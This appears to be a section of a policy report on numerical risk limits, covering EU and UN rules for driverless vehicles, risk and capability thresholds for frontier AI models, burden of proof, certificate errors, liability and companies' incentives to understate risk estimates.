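*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), non-binding guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the footnote is only one example and that manufacturers may use any metric, quantitative or qualitative. It lists deaths, injuries, collisions and impact energy as possible metrics, and allows rates per hour, kilometre or trip.

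The choice of unit alone can change how strict a limit is for a given vehicle. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 5 deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle that averages 20 km/h, but only 1.25 for a truck that averages 80 km/h. A manufacturer of slow vehicles would therefore prefer a limit per hour to one per kilometre.

Manufacturers also choose which human-driven service to use for comparison. The guidance pairs robotaxis with taxis, shuttles with buses and driverless freight vehicles with trucks. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that accident databases differ in their definitions and in how many accidents go unreported. People involved in fatal crashes also don't represent the average careful driver, so a limit based on those crashes may be too lenient. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compensate by setting a stricter limit and tightening it over time. Without good data,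 manufacturers may propose a case based on expert judgement.

The guidance describes three ways to estimate the remaining risk. Manufacturers can simulate many traffic scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs, or run new software on recordings of whole journeys. They can also identify the faults that must occur together to cause a rare accident and test for each fault separately.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, and a fatal crash requires a camera fault and a radar fault in the same hour. If the faults are independent, each can have a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, because the product is 10⁻⁷. About 9,500 hours without a fault would support the claim for each sensor, while supporting the crash limit directly would take 30 million hours without a death. But if only 1 percent of the faults have a shared cause, such as heavy snow, the true crash rate is more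 than 30 times the limit.

### Pass or fail in a car park

The same EU regulation also contains pass-or-fail tests. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds more such tests for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the cap of 1,500 vehicles for that use. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing these tests. The amendment leaves point 7.1.1 and its footnote unchanged.

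In one test, the authority places an object as small as the smallest person the system can detect in eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. If these were eight random trials, a car that stopped every time would have an upper bound of 31 percent on its probability of a collision. The test can show that the car is able to stop in difficult places, but not how rarely it fails to. A statistical limit might not cover the foot of a ramp if cars seldom meet a child there. The scenario tests and the limit on deaths therefore complement each other.

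### The UN's safety case

The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft.

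The manufacturer instead presents a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities can audit the company and demand further tests, and the company must monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems. According to the forum's March session report, which accompanies UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

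A safety case can cover dangers that nobody can sample, and it can combine crash statistics with engineering arguments. But without a numerical limit, two authorities could read the same case and disagree on whether the risk is unreasonable. Each country could still add a limit, since countries may adopt stricter rules than the global regulation, according to Sidley. Sidley also notes that binding American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective. A fixed δ with a fixed test would fit that requirement better than a safety case does.

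The approach also depends heavily on monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises the forum's documents, describes European Commission research on possible warning signs of a crash. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time, judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead. Guessing would give 50 percent. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms from such an indicator would still be false.

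In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether the rules need to change for vehicles in which one AI model does all the driving. It was concerned that investigators can't easily see how such a model reaches decisions or find the cause of an accident. Safety cases that rely on explaining the design will be harder to write for these vehicles, so evidence about how often the vehicles fail will matter more.

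UN Regulation 185, one of the two new texts, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

For the most advanced general-purpose models, a regulator could set a threshold for the risk itself or for something easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues propose using each kind of threshold for a different purpose.

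| Threshold | What it limits | Main weakness | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | Only loosely related to risk | Choosing which models to examine |
| Capability | What a model can do | Leaves out attackers' numbers and society's defences | Triggering safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds and informing decisions |

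Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these thresholds concern the harm society wants to avoid. A regulator can also express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

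The strongest argument against basing regulation on probabilistic safety measures is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI systems reliably. One reason is that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. General-purpose models also have so many effects that the regulator has to decide which ones a developer is accountable for.

A risk threshold could help set a capability threshold. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to the yearly probability of a biological attack. Suppose also that ten groups attempt an attack each year, and that a model with a certain skill would raise each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add about 5 percentage points to the yearly probability. That skill should therefore trigger a requirement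 for safeguards that stop at least 99.8 percent of the added successes, which would reduce the added probability to about 0.01 percentage points. If 100 groups tried each year, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.98 percent.

The required safeguards therefore depend on the number of groups, which the company can't observe and the government may know only roughly. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues advise using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests, but the release wouldn't be blocked automatically. Better estimates would justify relying more on the limit.

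This recommendation suits biological attacks better than it suits the advice line, because testers can measure the line's failure probability directly. If they can't show that the line meets δ, the regulator has good reason to refuse a certificate without further weighing.

The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same. If a limit applies only to the risk each AI model adds, the total can grow with the number of models. If five companies each release four models a year, and each model may add a risk of 1 in 10,000, together they may add 0.2 percent a year.

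### Numerical limits since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies didn't appear to have set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Sixteen companies had just promised in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define them in terms of capabilities instead of probabilities.

The EU's later code of practice still accepts capability tiers, and neither Jackson and colleagues nor Levy and Perl found much sign of numerical limits in 2026. These findings don't rule out such limits in companies' internal rules. The clearest official example of a number is still the EU's footnote on driverless vehicles, which is optional.

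### Who has to prove it

When there is little evidence, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose δ is 1 percent and the advice line fails on 3 of 100 randomly chosen heart-attack calls. The one-sided 95 percent confidence bounds on the failure probability are 0.8 percent (lower) and 7.6 percent (upper), so the test can't establish at that confidence whether the line meets the limit. The hospital group therefore loses if it has to prove that the line meets the limit, and the regulator loses if it has to prove that the line breaks the limit, even though the best estimate is three times δ.

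The EU's rules on automated driving put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk and justify its choice of data. The draft AEGIS bill would put it on the government, which would have to persuade a judge to suspend a frontier model. One advantage of the EU's approach is that the company can usually collect more evidence than the government, and at lower cost. It also gives the company a reason to run longer tests, whereas a company whose model is presumed safe until proven dangerous gains nothing by testing more.

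After approval, a regulator might reasonably take on the burden of proof itself, because a hospital that already depends on a company's AI systems could suffer if one ambiguous result suddenly shut them down. The regulator then needs access to the company's records, or it will rarely be able to meet that burden.

### Certificates that turn out to be wrong

The law also has to allow for systems that pass by luck. A system just over the limit passes with probability α, but much worse systems rarely pass. In a test of 299 calls with no failures allowed, a system that fails on 2 percent of calls passes about 0.24 percent of the time, and one that fails on 3 percent passes about 0.01 percent of the time. A badly wrong certificate is therefore more likely to result from unrepresentative calls or a poor judge than from luck alone, and α doesn't cover either of those causes.

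Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between wrongly approving and wrongly blocking a system as another value judgement. Suppose wrongly approving the advice line would do nine times as much damage as wrongly refusing it. If *P* is the regulator's degree of belief that the line exceeds the limit, refusal is the better choice when

9 × *P* > 1 × (1 − *P*), or *P* > 10 percent

The regulator can't use α for *P*, but conservative Bayesian inference could provide a value for *P*. Whoever sets δ should also set the required confidence, because otherwise a company could meet a strict limit with a weak test.

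### Liability after a certified system fails

Suppose a man having a heart attack calls the certified advice line, follows its advice to rest, and dies. His death doesn't show that the certificate was wrong, because a δ of 1 percent permits an average of 20 failures a year in 2,000 calls. Thirty failures in a year would give the regulator good grounds to reopen the case, because a line exactly at the limit would have that many or more in only about 2 percent of years.

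According to Ciuffo and colleagues, approval under the EU's driving rules means that the authority deems the remaining risk acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for compliance throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicles perform consistently with the assessment made before approval. Under the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer alone is responsible for a parking system's compliance, even if another company operates the system. These duties are owed to the authorities and don't determine who should compensate a victim.

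The four factors from negligence law suggest how much weight a certificate deserves in a claim for damages. The certificate is good evidence of how likely failure is in the tested domain, but it isn't evidence that the hospital group took every reasonable precaution. If the group knew of a $10,000 fix that would have prevented this failure, the certificate shouldn't excuse the group for leaving it out.

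Full immunity for certified systems would remove an incentive to improve them. Suppose the group must pay $5 million for each of the two deaths expected in a year. A $3 million improvement that prevents one of them would save the group money. With immunity, the group would pay for the improvement and save nothing, and the victims' families would bear the loss from any deaths. Automatic compensation would keep the incentive without requiring anyone to prove that the certificate was wrong. But it would raise the price of a service that might prevent more deaths than it causes.

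### The incentive to report a low estimate

A fixed limit gives a company a reason to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that uncertain, subjective methods make doing so easy. If an analyst reduces each of five probabilities in an attack chain by a third, each change may look defensible, but the final estimate falls to about an eighth of its original value.

One proposal is for companies to use external assessors and have each one estimate only one step, such as the chance that an attacker obtains a biological agent. An assessor who doesn't know the other figures can't easily adjust an estimate to bring the total just below the limit. The assessors might still all underestimate the risk because they want the company's next contract, so the regulator should choose them.

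Companies can also divide a large increase in risk into small ones. If each update may add at most 1 in 10,000 to a yearly risk, ten updates that each add 0.9 in 10,000 all pass, although together they add nine times the permitted amount. Measuring every update against the same baseline would prevent this.

False estimates can be deterred by fines only if someone is likely to discover them. If a low estimate saves a company $10 million and the regulator would detect it 20 percent of the time, the fine must exceed $50 million to deter the company. A year of calls to the advice line would reveal a serious underestimate. A false estimate of a catastrophic risk might never be discovered, so the regulator would have to check the company's reasoning before release and, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, may need to make its own estimate.
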